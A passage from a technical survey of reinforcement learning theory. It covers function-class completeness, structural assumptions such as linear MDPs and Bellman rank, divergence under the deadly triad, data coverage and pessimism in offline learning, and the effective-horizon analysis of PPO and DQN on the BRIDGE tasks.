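| h | 0.45 | 1 | 0.9 and 1, which is f |

The class that contains only f is complete. Adding g breaks completeness because the class lacks h, and adding h restores it. Adding functions can't break realizability, because a class that contains the right answer will still contain it. Li's thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that one would not expect a single extra function to make learning much harder. Engineers routinely enlarge their networks, but they can't tell from the definition whether this brings them closer to completeness. The class of all possible functions is complete, but learning with it is as hard as learning a table of values.

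Steier writes that one can rarely verify in advance that completeness holds for a given class and task. Zanette, in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, reports that researchers consider this condition too strong to hold in practice.

### Linear MDPs and other structural assumptions

One way to ensure completeness is to assume that the environment itself is simple. In a linear MDP, the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, and so is the probability of each next state:

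r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

For any function V of the next state, the expected reward plus the expected value of V is then

φ(s, a) · (θ + Σ μ(s′)V(s′))

This is again linear in the features, however complicated V may be.

LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds, is the standard algorithm for linear MDPs. It resembles UCBVI, the optimistic tabular algorithm, but uses regression on the features where UCBVI averages over visits. Its bonus is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β is a constant, φ is the feature vector of the state-action pair, and the matrix Λ records how often the agent has seen each direction in feature space. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this reduces to about β/√n after n visits, which is the tabular bonus.

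With d features and episodes of H steps, the bound on regret after T steps is about √(d³H³T), according to *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ϵ-Greedy Exploration* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2022). It does not depend on the number of states, which is a big improvement on tabular bounds. But with d = H = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is no lower than the largest possible regret for the first 10^12 steps. It also makes the demanding assumption that the d features are known and determine the probability of every possible next state, which for a robot with a camera means every possible next image. A network that learns its own features does not have them in advance.

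Researchers have looked for weaker conditions that still limit how much there is to explore. One is that the Bellman rank is low. The Bellman rank is the rank of a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate Q-function. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, in the states that the policy reaches at a given step.

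*Bellman Rank*, a set of slides from Brantley and Kakade's course, pairs this measure with an algorithm called optimistic elimination. The agent picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest return and runs its policy. If the candidate's Bellman errors are zero on the states the policy visits, the policy earns the predicted return, so it must be optimal. If not, the agent discards every candidate that does not fit the new data. Each failure adds a row to the matrix that is linearly independent of the earlier rows, so, ignoring sampling noise, a matrix of rank d allows only about d failures.

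Later measures generalise this idea.

| Measure | What has to be small | What the class has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman rank | The rank of the matrix of average Bellman errors | It contains Q\* |
| Bilinear class | The dimension of two vectors, one for the policy and one for the candidate, whose product bounds the candidate's error | It contains the true value function or model |
| Bellman-eluder dimension | The longest run of situations in which small Bellman errors so far do not rule out a large one next | It contains Q\* and is Bellman complete |
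| Decision-estimation coefficient | The reward an agent must give up for each unit of information about the true model | In the basic theory, it contains the true model |

The bilinear framework covers tasks in which the optimal state values and Q-values are both linear in known features. Weisz, Szepesvári and György report that polynomially many samples then suffice for any number of actions. They also proved that the exponential lower bound applies again if linearity holds only in states the agent can reach. The positive result therefore requires features that fit even states the agent cannot reach.

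The decision-estimation coefficient has matching lower bounds, and its basic theory does not require Bellman completeness. Analyses tend to need that assumption when the learner has only value functions. For example, *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) assumes it when bounding its own version of the coefficient through coverability, a measure of how well a single dataset could cover everything the policies reach.

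None of these measures has yet given a practical bound for a deep network. Liu and colleagues report that the Bellman rank is hard to estimate for networks, and that the eluder dimension, which the third measure builds on, is at least exponential even for two-layer networks.

### Whether completeness is necessary

Many algorithms need completeness because of the double-sampling problem. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, so its true value is 0.5. The correct Q-function misses every sampled target by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. A wrong function that assigns 0.5 to the action and to both next states has zero error on the same data. The correct function's error comes entirely from unpredictable randomness in the next state.

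GOLF, an algorithm that also relies on optimism, corrects for this by subtracting the error of the best predictor in the class. That cancels the noise only if the class contains the right predictor for each candidate, which completeness guarantees.

Completeness becomes unnecessary if a simulator lets the agent return to states it has already visited. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) have the agent go back to the same state, repeat the same action and average over the many next states that result. Their algorithm, SimGolf, needs only value realizability and low coverability, and the learned policy runs without the simulator. SimGolf would take too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, takes less computation but makes stronger assumptions. Mhammedi and colleagues describe RVFS as a counterpart, with provable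 guarantees, to methods that combine search with a value network, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero.

Resets are easy in a video game but nearly impossible for a robot outdoors. They are trivial for a language model without outside tools, because a program can load any partial response and continue from there. Appending a given token to a response always leads to the same next state, so there are no random transitions to cause a double-sampling problem. Part of the theoretical case for completeness therefore does not apply to language models, although realizability and the limits on exploration still do.

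It is an open problem whether online learning without resets needs completeness. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* asks whether value realizability and low coverability are enough to learn from a polynomial number of samples, and Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that they are not. Proving the conjecture would require a family with far more MDPs than Q-functions, roughly 2^(2^H) against 2^H. Otherwise, known results for model classes would already solve the problem. Li knew of no such construction. Li's page still listed the problem as open in August 2026, and no solution appears to have been published.

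*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Foster and colleagues that realizability is not enough for learning from a fixed dataset, even when the data cover the states well. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses a complete class of only four functions to show that completeness is not always enough when the dataset has gaps.

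### Are large networks close enough?

Even if realizability nearly holds, a small approximation error can cause a large loss. Li considers it plausible that it nearly holds, because a big enough network can approximate almost any function. Weisz and colleagues consider the case where d linear features represent the values of every policy to within ε. They report that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a policy within about √d × ε of the best, but that getting within a constant multiple of ε can take exponentially many. With 10,000 features and an error of 0.001 in the values, a polynomial number of queries therefore guarantees only a policy within about 0.1 of the best.

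*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* finds the same factor of √d when a linear class is almost complete. In the less favourable case where the features fit only Q\*, the exponential lower bounds apply even when the fit is exact.

A larger network also gives the learner more candidates to rule out. Many of the bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16 billion) functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Such a bound is therefore already in the billions of episodes before it is multiplied by any factor for the horizon or the accuracy.

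Neural tangent kernel theory does not require counting functions. When a network is extremely wide, training barely changes its parameters, so its output is almost a linear function of features fixed at the start, and results for linear classes apply. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis that needs a width on the order of T¹³ for T episodes, which is 10^39 units for 1,000 episodes. A network in this regime also does not learn new features, which is much of what makes deep learning work. Learning even a single ReLU neuron, the simplest common building block of a network, to accuracy ε can take on the order of (1/ε)^d samples, where d is the number of inputs. For ε = 0.1 and 100 inputs, that is 10^100 samples.

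Their own analysis allows networks that learn features, and a width on the order of √T is enough for a two-layer network, where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, that is about 1,000 units, ignoring constants, which is a realistic size. The theorem assumes that the Q-functions are suitably smooth, that training finds the best possible fit in every episode, and that replayed data are independent samples.

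Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thinks that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies regret bounds under some prior that nobody has yet described. A prior assigns a weight to each possible environment, and a regret bound under that prior limits the weighted average loss across environments. Her view is compatible with the exponential lower bounds, because the environments in those proofs could have very little weight. It would also explain why networks succeed where worst-case theory predicts failure.

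Any algorithm that does well in some set of environments satisfies a regret bound under a prior concentrated on that set. The claim that an algorithm satisfies such a bound is therefore informative only once someone describes the prior and shows that it covers the environments people care about. Until then, nobody can use the claim to argue that a particular trained policy is safe. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Pathak, who works with Kosoy, argues that aligning superintelligent AI will require learning algorithms that come with proofs of efficiency.

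### The deadly triad

Learned values can diverge even when the class is both realizable and complete. In 1995 Leemon Baird published a counterexample, which textbooks usually present with seven states. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The policy under evaluation always moves to state 7. The estimates use eight weights:

- the value of each state i from 1 to 6 is 2wᵢ + w₀
- the value of state 7 is w₇ + 2w₀

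Setting all the weights to zero gives the right values. Eight weights arranged this way can represent any values for the seven states, so the class is complete.

Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. States 1 to 6 then have the value 3, and state 7 has the value 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. If training visits all seven states equally often, six estimates are too low by 8.88 and push the shared weight w₀ up. State 7's estimate is too high by only 0.12, so it pushes w₀ down slightly. Because w₀ counts double in state 7, that state's value rises faster than the others. All the targets rise with it, and the estimates grow without limit.

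In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination that causes this divergence the deadly triad: function approximation, targets based on the learner's own estimates, and training on states visited by a different policy. Removing any one of them stops the divergence in this example. For example, an agent that followed the policy under evaluation would spend nearly all its time in state 7, where the updates pull the values down. Solving the whole regression problem at each sweep would also stop the divergence, because here that is the same as exact value iteration. Completeness guarantees that a good fit exists at every step, but small gradient updates may not reach it before the targets change.

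Deep Q-learning has all three ingredients, yet it usually works. In a 2018 study on Atari games, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues found no values growing without limit, but many runs produced values that were impossibly high. With rewards clipped to at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no true return can exceed 100, and the networks often predicted more than that before recovering. Such runs tended to score worse. The problem was rarer when the targets came from an older copy of the network, a common stabilising trick. Baird's example shows that no general convergence proof exists for this kind of update, so practitioners have to monitor the values, but it does not mean that deep Q-learning will fail.

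### Enough samples but too much computation

Most of the bounds so far count samples and ignore computing time. In 2022 researchers proved that for some tasks with linear optimal values, polynomially many samples are enough, but no algorithm can solve the tasks in polynomial time unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most complexity theorists doubt.

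*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proves that learning is NP-hard in an intermediate case, where the features fit the values of some policies but not all. Pathak and Kosoy found a similar boundary in robust bandits, a one-step problem. An algorithm can learn one class of these tasks with few samples and little computation, but most ways of widening the class make the problem NP-hard.

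A later result strengthened the 2022 bound from "not polynomial" to "exponential" by assuming a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, solving certain logic problems takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its models had disproved the hypothesis, and Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported that independent researchers were examining the claim. If the disproof is correct, the randomised version is also false, and the proof of the exponential bound rests on a false assumption. The 2022 bound would be unaffected, because it depends only on NP and RP being different.

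When a linear class is Bellman complete, researchers know how to learn from few samples but not, in general, how to do so with an efficient algorithm. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) explains that the usual exploration bonus is not a linear function of the features, so adding it can take the targets outside the class. This does no harm in a linear MDP, because every function of the next state has a linear target. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for tasks with deterministic transitions. These include text generation, but a language model would also need known features that make the linear class complete.

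## Whether the data cover what a good policy does

A network that can represent the right values still has to learn them from data, and the data may contain little about the situations a good policy would meet. This problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. For example, a hospital might want a better treatment policy but have only the records of past patients.

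In supervised learning, researchers can estimate a classifier's error by running it on held-out examples. This doesn't work for a new treatment policy learned from medical records, because the records show only what followed the treatments doctors chose. The new policy also changes which states come next. If it gives a drug earlier, its patients will reach the later stages of the illness in conditions that few past patients were in, so the learner has little data on how to treat them.

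Choosing the action with the highest estimated value adds to the problem. Among many actions with few records, some look good by chance, so the learned policy drifts towards states and actions whose values are overestimated. An online agent would try these actions, get poor results and correct its estimates, but an offline learner can't try them.

### The concentrability coefficient

Importance sampling is one way to evaluate a new policy from old data. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by a weight, the probability that the new policy would choose those actions divided by the probability that the old policy would. The weighted average is correct in expectation and requires no function class. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show the drawback with a task that has one state and two actions. The old policy chooses between the actions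 with equal probability at every step, and the new one always takes action 1. In episodes of H steps, only one in 2^H on average contains action 1 at every step, and its weight is 2^H. For H = 30, that is about one episode in a billion. Yet the task is easy, because the state never changes and a few hundred trials of each action would be enough.

The concentrability coefficient avoids this by comparing visits to states and actions instead of whole episodes:

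C(π) = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of time that policy π takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the share of the dataset with that state and action. In the one-state task, the new policy always takes action 1, which makes up half the data, so C is 2 for any horizon. In the corridor, the best policy from cell 2 moves right three times, taking a third of its steps in each of cells 2, 3 and 4. If rightward moves from cell 4 make up 1% of the data, C is at least 33.

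With a Bellman-complete class F, Jiang and Xie show that n records are enough to estimate the value of π to within about

V/(1−γ) × √(C(π) × log(|F|/δ) / n)

where V is the largest possible return. The amount of data needed therefore grows in proportion to C(π).

The coefficient can still grow exponentially if the learner needs data for every policy. In the tree from the previous section, H left-or-right choices lead to 2^H outcomes. Their shares of the final choices in the dataset add up to at most 1, so at least one outcome has a share of 2^−H or less. Some policy always reaches that outcome, so its ratio at the last step is at least 2^H. No dataset can therefore keep the coefficient below 2^H for every policy in the tree. Text generation has the same structure, because each choice of token leads to a different partial response.

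Covering one good policy is much easier. A dataset of that policy's own episodes covers it with a coefficient of 1, even in the tree. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that the coefficient for the best policy is often much smaller than the maximum over all policies. But standard methods need more coverage. Jiang and Xie's analysis of fitted Q-iteration, the theoretical model for deep Q-learning, requires the data to cover both the best policy and whatever policy the method learns. Nobody knows the learned policy in advance, so the theorem assumes coverage of every policy the class can produce.

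### Pessimism

Pessimistic algorithms need data on only one good policy. Suppose treatment A worked for 7,000 of 10,000 patients and treatment B worked for all 4 who received it. A learner that compares averages picks B. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 0.01 for A and 0.68 for B, so a pessimistic learner, which compares the lower limits of 0.69 and 0.32, picks A. This choice is right if A is the better treatment, but if B is better, it could reduce the success rate by as much as 0.31, because there were too few data on B to raise its lower limit above A's.

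Pessimistic value iteration extends this to several steps. In Steier's notation, its central formula is

estimated Q = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ has to be at least as large as the likely error of the estimate. The algorithm works as follows.

1. It starts at the last step of the episode and estimates the value of each action in each state.
2. It subtracts the penalty, which is small where there are many similar records and large where there are few.
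3. It takes the highest penalised value in each state as the value of that state, and moves back one step.
4. At the end, it outputs the policy that picks the action with the highest penalised value everywhere.

This is UCBVI with the sign of the bonus reversed, because an offline learner should avoid unfamiliar actions instead of exploring them.

If the penalties are valid, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the penalties that the comparison policy would accumulate in an average episode. Penalties in states that the comparison policy never visits don't matter. Jiang and Xie give a version for general function classes, in which the shortfall has the same form as the error bound above and contains only the comparison policy's coefficient. If the data don't cover the best policy, the bound still applies to the best policy they do cover. The policy that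 collected the data has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data the learned policy should be at least nearly as good as that one. If every doctor in a dataset followed the same mediocre routine, the guarantee may ensure only that the learned policy is nearly as good as that routine.

The theorem also requires the function class to contain the Q-function of every candidate policy and to be Bellman complete for the comparison policy.

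### When good coverage is not enough

In 2019 Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that offline learning needs more than data covering all policies and a function class containing the right values. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their MDPs, the agent makes only one real decision, between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action is worth 3/8 of the maximum, ignoring discounting. The risky action leads to a random state in a hidden group, and from there to a prize with a probability of either 1/4 or 1/2, depending on the MDP. The learner only has to find out which probability applies.

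The dataset mixes the hidden group with decoy states that the agent can never reach. The group makes up half of the states when its chance of the prize is 1/4, and a quarter of them when the chance is 1/2. In both cases an eighth of the records from these states lead to the prize, and the frequencies of the other outcomes match too. Only repeated records of the same state help to tell the cases apart, and these are rare when there are many states. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states. For the camera with about 10^3010 possible pictures, that is about 10^1003 samples, even though there are only two candidate Q-functions and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16.

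Real datasets contain no unreachable states, so Foster and colleagues proved a second bound for data collected by actual policies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is the smallest of S^(1/3), 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is a limit on the coefficient. For C = 64 it is at most 4 samples, so it is informative only when coverage is considerably worse. Both proofs also rely on random transitions. When transitions are deterministic, realizability and coverage of all policies are enough, but this is little help for text, where no dataset can cover all policies.

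A dataset can be inadequate even if an expert chooses it. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2021) lets an oracle that knows the whole family of possible MDPs choose in advance which state-action pairs to record. The learner then sees the exact reward and transition probabilities for each pair. Even when the values are linear in d known features, some problems need about (1/(1−γ))^d recorded pairs, or 10^20 for γ = 0.99 and d = 10. Some of these problems are easy for an agent that can choose each query after seeing the previous answers.

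*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (February 2026) studies data that cover only the best policy. Its negative result holds even though the function class is Bellman complete and contains Q\*. In its example, the agent first chooses between two actions, u and v, whose average rewards differ by a small Δ. The better action leads to room B through one of many intermediate states, and the other leads to room A. In room B, action z gives a reward of 1. In room A, z gives 0, one of two other actions gives 1, and the other gives −2. The dataset contains only action z in both rooms.

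An agent that knows everything can get 1 from either room, so the Q-functions don't reveal which room an intermediate state leads to. A learner in room A can't risk the two untried actions and gets nothing. To avoid this, it needs to know whether u or v leads to B, but the records are separate transitions rather than whole episodes. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or wait until the same intermediate state appears in two records, which takes about √S. With fewer samples than either method needs, it can only guess, and it loses about a half on average, even though the optimal values of u and v differ by only Δ. Records of whole episodes would solve this small example, but the paper proves a similar bound for a longer version with whole episodes.

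This doesn't contradict the guarantee for pessimism, which assumes a class that contains the Q-function of every candidate policy. Here the class contains only optimal Q-functions, so the learner can't use it to estimate what a cautious policy would earn. The paper also lists conditions that make learning possible, such as a clear margin between the best action and the rest. Another is a penalty in the objective for departing from a reference policy, though the guarantee then applies to reward minus the penalty. A third approach assumes a second function class containing the ratio d/μ for a good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) does this to avoid assuming either completeness or coverage of all policies. Foster and colleagues warn that without prior knowledge such a class may have to be prohibitively large.

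Similar failures occur with real networks. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, trained policies on six standard control tasks and used the last hidden layer of each value network as features. They estimated the value of each final policy from a million of its own samples plus data from other policies. In a simulated walking task, where values averaged about 337, the typical error rose from 14 to 68 after they added two million samples of random behaviour. When they instead added a million samples from a weaker policy and used a fitted-Q method, the error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of 24 cases.

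The policy's own data made up at least a third of every dataset, so the concentrability coefficient was at most about 3. Poor coverage therefore can't explain the errors. They probably arose because the features could represent the final values but not the intermediate targets, which is a failure of completeness. The study froze the features, so a network that keeps learning them might do better or worse.

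### Coverability

Coverage also matters for online agents, which collect their own data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for all policies in a class. It depends on the task and the policies, so it can be defined without a dataset. They prove that it can also be calculated by finding, at each step, the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches each state-action pair, and adding these probabilities over all pairs. Coverability is the largest of these sums across steps.

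In the corridor, a robot that starts in cell 2 can be in cell 2 or cell 4 at its third move, and it can go either way from each. That gives four pairs of cell and move. The robot can reach any one of them with certainty, so the coverability is 4. In the binary tree, the sum at the last step is 2^H.

Xie and colleagues showed that if Bellman completeness holds, GOLF, the optimistic algorithm from the previous section, has regret of about H × √(C × T × log|F|) over T episodes, where C is the coverability. GOLF doesn't need the distribution that would give good coverage as an input. When coverability is low, policies overlap in the states and actions they reach, so data from earlier policies soon cover most of what a new policy will visit.

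This is an advance for tasks with images. If every picture shows which cell the robot is in, replacing cell numbers with pictures leaves the coverability at no more than 4, despite the 2^10,000 possible pictures. Adding people who walk past in the background doesn't raise it either, as long as the robot's actions don't affect them. But the bound still depends on the size of the network. For the billion-parameter network in the previous section, with H = 10 and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, and ignoring constants, the bound is vacuous for the first four trillion episodes, even in the corridor.

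Online learning also can't rely on the weaker condition that made pessimism work, which is that the data cover the best policy. Some distribution meets this condition in every task, because the best policy generates one itself, so the existence of such a distribution doesn't make exploration easier. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* adds that low coverability helps learners that have a class of value functions, but not those that have only a class of policies, even with a simulator.

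### Measuring coverage for a large network

Calculating the concentrability coefficient requires knowing how often a policy visits each state, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The best policy is itself unknown. A large sample doesn't solve this, because the coefficient is a maximum over states, and the states that determine it may be absent from the sample. Suppose a good policy spends 1% of its time in situations that the data-collecting process records once in a billion times. The coefficient is then at least 10 million, but a dataset of a million records will almost certainly contain none of these situations.

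Steier suggests proxies such as leverage scores, which measure how unusual a feature vector is compared with those in the dataset. In a linear MDP with known features, such scores give valid penalties for pessimism. Practitioners often apply the same formula to the last layer of a network, but Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the guarantee. The network may give a new image almost the same features as a familiar one even though the right action is different, and the score would then wrongly indicate that the data cover the new image.

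Another common approach penalises the learned policy for choosing actions that the old policy rarely chose. Jiang and Xie consider this a weak safeguard, because small differences multiply over an episode. If the new policy makes each of 100 chosen actions 10% more likely, the whole episode becomes about 14,000 times more likely. The usual penalty, the logarithm of that ratio, is only 9.5.

A practitioner can therefore use a proxy to reject a policy but not to prove that it is safe. If the scores show that a policy often takes actions with little support in the data, that is a good reason not to deploy it, and Steier recommends collecting more data first. Good scores mean only that this check found no problem.

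Importance sampling can give a valid bound when episodes are short or the new policy stays close to the old one. It needs the probability that the old policy gave each recorded action, which software can log but hospital records rarely contain. It doesn't require realizability or completeness, and it works even if the network's inputs don't capture the full state. If the new policy makes no action more than 5% more likely than the old one did, the weights over 20 steps are at most 2.7, and a few thousand episodes may be enough for a useful estimate. Over 1,000 steps, the weights can reach about 10^21 under the same limit. If the task is long and the new policy differs much from the old one, the practitioner has to collect new data by running the new policy, at first under supervision or in a simulator.

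## Horizon, exploration and how well the bounds predict deep reinforcement learning

An agent that collects its own data can fill gaps in its coverage by trying new actions. The simplest way is to act at random, which works badly when a reward depends on many correct actions in a row.

### Random exploration

Suppose a lock takes 50 steps to open, and only one of three possible actions is right at each step. A single mistake jams the lock until the next episode, and the agent gets a reward only for opening it. An agent that acts at random opens the lock about once in 3^50 (7 × 10^23) episodes. For a lock like this with A actions and H steps, random exploration needs about A^H episodes.

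A systematic agent needs far fewer episodes, because the lock has only 51 states, one for each step and one for being jammed. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) shows that when transitions are deterministic, R-MAX needs at most S × A × H steps, where S is the number of states. For the lock this is 7,650 steps, or 153 episodes. The agent keeps returning to the furthest step it has reached and trying an action it has not yet tried there.

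R-MAX loses this advantage if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in the earlier tree with one rewarded leaf. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a deterministic task of this kind on which it needs about A^H/2 episodes to have an even chance of finding the best policy.

The difference between 7 × 10^23 episodes and 153 explains why theorists focus on exploration bonuses. Yet the most widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms mostly don't use them. DQN (deep Q-network), the standard form of deep Q-learning, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. PPO samples actions from its current policy. In the worst case both should fail on long tasks, but in practice they often succeed.

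### The BRIDGE dataset

To find out which bounds predict success, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks. It contains 67 tasks based on Atari games, 55 levels from the computer-generated Procgen games, and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. Many bounds depend on quantities such as the number of states, which nobody knew for many of these games. The researchers therefore wrote a program that tried every action in every reachable state, recorded the results, and then merged states that looked and behaved the same. The finished tables have from tens to tens of millions of states.

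Episodes in the 155 tasks are limited to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the tables manageable. In most of the Atari tasks, each action lasts half a second, so a 50-step episode covers 25 seconds of play. Some games appear several times with different episode lengths, so the tasks are not all independent tests.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained PPO and DQN on each task for up to five million steps, and counted the steps each algorithm needed to find a policy with the highest possible return. PPO succeeded on 95 tasks and DQN on 117. The researchers also used the tables to calculate five theoretical bounds on the number of steps needed for each task.

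### Acting greedily on the random policy's values

Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value under the policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. The tables also show that, unexpectedly, this is optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, about two-thirds. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

The corridor from the first section has this property. If the robot moves right from cell 2 and then wanders at random, its expected return is 0.37, because it sometimes reaches the good charger. Moving left gives 0.1. Moving right also has the higher value in cells 3 and 4, so an agent that compares these values always goes right. The values are far too low, since the best policy earns 0.81 from cell 2, but the agent only needs to know which action has the higher value.

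The property fails if the weak charger gives a reward of 0.6. Moving right from cell 2 and then moving at random is now worth 0.54, so the agent goes left. One sweep of the Bellman equation corrects this by using the value of the best action in cell 3 instead of the average over actions, which raises the value of moving right to 0.63. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the BRIDGE tasks need very few such sweeps.

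### GORP and the effective horizon

GORP, short for "greedy over random policy", is a learning algorithm based on this pattern. It works as follows.

1. From the start state, the agent tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times per sequence.
2. It finds the sequence with the highest average return and permanently fixes the first action of that sequence.
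3. In later episodes it replays the fixed actions and then chooses the next one in the same way, until it has fixed all H actions.

Each choice takes A^k × m episodes of H steps, and the agent makes H choices, so the total is H² × A^k × m steps, or H² × A^E, where E = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest E that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for some tasks with effective horizon E, every algorithm needs on the order of H²A^E/E steps, so the exponential term is not specific to GORP.

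Their examples resemble the lock. If the only reward is for opening it, just one in 3^49 random continuations of the right first action succeeds. GORP needs about that many episodes to identify that action, so the effective horizon is about 50, the same as the real horizon. If each right action instead earns a reward of 1 until the first mistake, a single trial of each action shows which one is right, so k and m are both 1 and the effective horizon is 1. GORP then opens the lock in 50² × 3 = 7,500 steps. It needs no more steps if the whole sum comes at the end of the episode, because GORP compares total returns.

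For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. With three actions, this gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10^25. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so the bound was over 100 times higher than what either algorithm needed.

The Freeway figure comes from a formula based on the gap in value between the best action and the next best. For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues instead worked through each table and bounded the probability that GORP would choose a wrong action, which can give much lower numbers. In a small grid world with 100-step episodes, a simple formula gives an effective horizon of about 8.5, or 116 million steps, while the detailed calculation gives less than 1.64, or about 61,000 steps.

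### How well the bounds predicted PPO

Two of the other bounds also concern agents that explore at random or search a few steps ahead. The covering length L is the number of random episodes needed for a 50% chance of visiting every state-action pair. The effective planning window W is how many steps ahead an agent must look to choose well if it ignores all later rewards.

The rank correlation in the table measures how well a bound orders tasks by difficulty, counting only the tasks PPO solved. The median error factor is the typical ratio between the bound and the number of steps PPO needed. The last column shows how often a bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed, using the best cut-off for that bound.

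| Bound | Steps | Rank correlation | Median error factor | Correct predictions of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | H × A^H/2 | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | H × L | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Optimism-based (R-MAX) | S × A × H | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective planning window | H² × A^W | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | H² × A^E | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

PPO solved 61% of the tasks, so always predicting success would be right almost as often as using the worst-case bound. The optimism-based bound was closest in absolute terms but barely indicated which tasks were harder. It counts every state, though PPO does not have to visit them all. The effective planning window, W, ranked the tasks by difficulty much better, but its typical error was enormous. When all rewards arrive at the end of an episode, W equals the full horizon even if random play easily reveals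 the right action.

The effective horizon predicted how PPO's results ranked the tasks about as well as DQN's results did, which had a rank correlation of 0.77 with PPO's. The effective horizon's correlation with DQN's results was 0.74. This is good evidence that the measure captures much of what made these tasks hard. The theorem concerns GORP, however, so it gives no guarantee for PPO or DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues proved similar bounds for two variants of GORP, one using a policy gradient and the other fitted Q-values, but these variants are also much simpler than the algorithms people use.

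The measure was worse at predicting the effect of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in training steps was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the effective planning window. Predicting no change gave a smaller median error than either measure, because shaping often made little difference.

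### What the study leaves out

In a deterministic task with a fixed start, an agent can succeed by memorising a single sequence of actions. GORP does this, and it found an optimal policy faster than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE tasks. A household robot could not succeed this way, because it never faces exactly the same situation twice.

The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, in which a network applies what it has learned in one state to similar states. Procgen was designed to test whether agents can handle new levels, but BRIDGE treats each level as a separate task, so a network could learn every level in BRIDGE perfectly and still fail on a new one.

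Computing the effective horizon requires the complete table of states, transitions and rewards. Anyone who has that table can calculate the best policy directly and doesn't need to predict whether PPO will find it. Laidlaw and colleagues could not build the tables for full-length Atari games, which have episodes of up to 27,000 steps, so they compared the algorithms' scores on seven games, also in deterministic versions. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and beat one of them in another three.

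### Random transitions

A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), addresses the first of these limitations. It made the BRIDGE tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action. In more than half of the modified tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best return.

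GORP no longer works well here because replaying the same actions leads to different states. Its replacement, SQIRL, trains a network to predict the return of random play from each state and action. It then applies the Bellman equation a few times using fitted values, fixes the policy for the current step, and collects new data for the next step. The network only has to predict well on data like its training data, a much weaker requirement than Bellman completeness for every function in a class.

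| Algorithm | Random-transition tasks solved, out of 155 |
|---|---|
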